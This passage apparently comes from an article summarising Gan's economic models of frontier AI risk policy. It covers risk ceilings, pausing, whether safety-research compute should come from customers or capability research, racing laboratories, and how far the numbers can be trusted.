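| AI research with older models only | Risk | 68% | 87% |

The ceiling does badly here because the company complies by going at full speed for 13 months, then operating dangerous models right at the ceiling for about 17 months. Learn-then-replay stays within the same ceiling with the same delay and leaves a 2 percent risk, or 8 percent in its cheapest version. A government that adopts a risk ceiling should therefore also require a lot of safety research before the hazard gets close to the ceiling.

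If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk from 75 to 80 percent by adding state risk, and making researchers use older models raises it to 92 percent.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. Compute builds up during the pause, so the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. The benefit could disappear if rushing made steps more dangerous, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for.

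### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan uses the same model to ask where the compute for extra safety research should come from. Unlike taking it from customers, taking it from capability research delays AI, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up but makes customers wait for better models.

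Gan first limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If customers give up all the compute, the results are:

| Policy | Starting risk of 75% | Starting risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share rises from 5% to 15% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Most of the extra safety research comes early | 51% | 14% |

Safety research is more useful early because it protects people from everything that comes later. It also takes less away from customers, since the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them then. The best schedule starts with more than a third of compute going to safety and returns to 5 percent once AI is halfway up the capability scale.

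Slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. Slowing research helps much more if the government accepts larger losses. With a limit on losses six times as high, the best combination lowers the risk from 75 to 21 percent, compared with a drop to 30 percent if only customers give up compute.

Whether it is better to take safety compute from customers or from capability research also depends on what happens to the research compute at the end of the period. If customers could then use more than 63.5 percent of all compute, they would lose a lot by waiting for it, so it is better to take the safety compute from them now. If they could use less than that, capability research should give up some compute too.

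But if research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, Gan finds that research should get less, however much customers could use later. Anthropic may be in this position. Its share sale filing indicates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and the company's own everyday use, so research's share may be below 64 percent.

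### How much to rely on the numbers

The AI Futures Project's judgments determine most of the results, and Gan presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates. The estimate of safety productivity has an especially weak basis. If the guess about safety cases had been 50 percent instead of 40, the estimate of σ would be about 30 percent lower. Under Gan's formulas with the same ceiling, learn-then-replay would need at least 0.89 of the new estimate instead of 0.69 of the old one.

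Many people think the starting risk is well below 75 percent. Gan repeats the calculation for 25, 10 and 5 percent, but the required productivities stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0102 a month for a 25 percent starting risk. If the government kept the ceiling at 0.0492, the required productivities would fall to about 0.35 and 0.46. A government that thinks AI is less dangerous can therefore make the original promises with much less confidence in safety research.

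A slower period leaves more time to learn. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, the required productivities fall to 0.50 and 0.59, even with a somewhat stricter ceiling. But customers would go without service for four years, and the loss over five years would rise from 13 to 43 percent. In the companion paper, the best schedule paid for by customers would lower the risk from 75 to 25 percent, rather than to 51 percent.

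A shorter period may be more likely, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for it range from 9 to 18 months. If the period lasts nine months and the ceiling stays the same, the required productivities rise to about 0.72 and 0.88 under Gan's formulas.

Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rule, that inspectors can tell safety research from capability research, and that assessors can measure the hazard. None of this is easy. Gan represents the rival only as the 12-month limit on delay, so the rival never reacts to what the company does.

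Competition could undo some of the benefit of safety research. In the model of three racing laboratories, Gan finds that a 25 percent rise in safety productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they would raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

The most important assumption may be that the danger ends with the period, for example because the finished AI helps make its successors safe. Suppose instead that the finished AI stays dangerous to operate, and the danger fades only as ordinary safety research continues. By Gan's formula for this case, the risk under learn-then-replay rises from 2 to about 5 percent at the estimated productivity, and from 8 to about 39 percent at a productivity of 0.69. For the companion paper's constant safety share, Gan reports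 a risk above 99 percent when danger continues. A government that only just met the ceiling on the last day would still face most of the danger after the period ended.

Measuring safety productivity, including how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, would improve the answer most. The government needs good evidence that productivity is above some minimum, not an exact figure. If it could rule out productivity below 0.69, it could promise both the ceiling and the deadline. Ruling out all values below the estimate would cut customers' five-year loss from 13 to 4.1 percent.

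Gan finds that knowing whether safety research also makes AI more capable is more useful for deciding who gives up compute. The answer affects how much delay and lost service a given amount of safety research causes.

Companies could start by measuring how well safety knowledge carries over, by developing a safety method on one model, applying it unchanged to the next and seeing how much of the improvement remains. If most of it disappeared with each new model, a year of safety research at the start would be a poor use of time. This test would not measure the chance of catastrophe.
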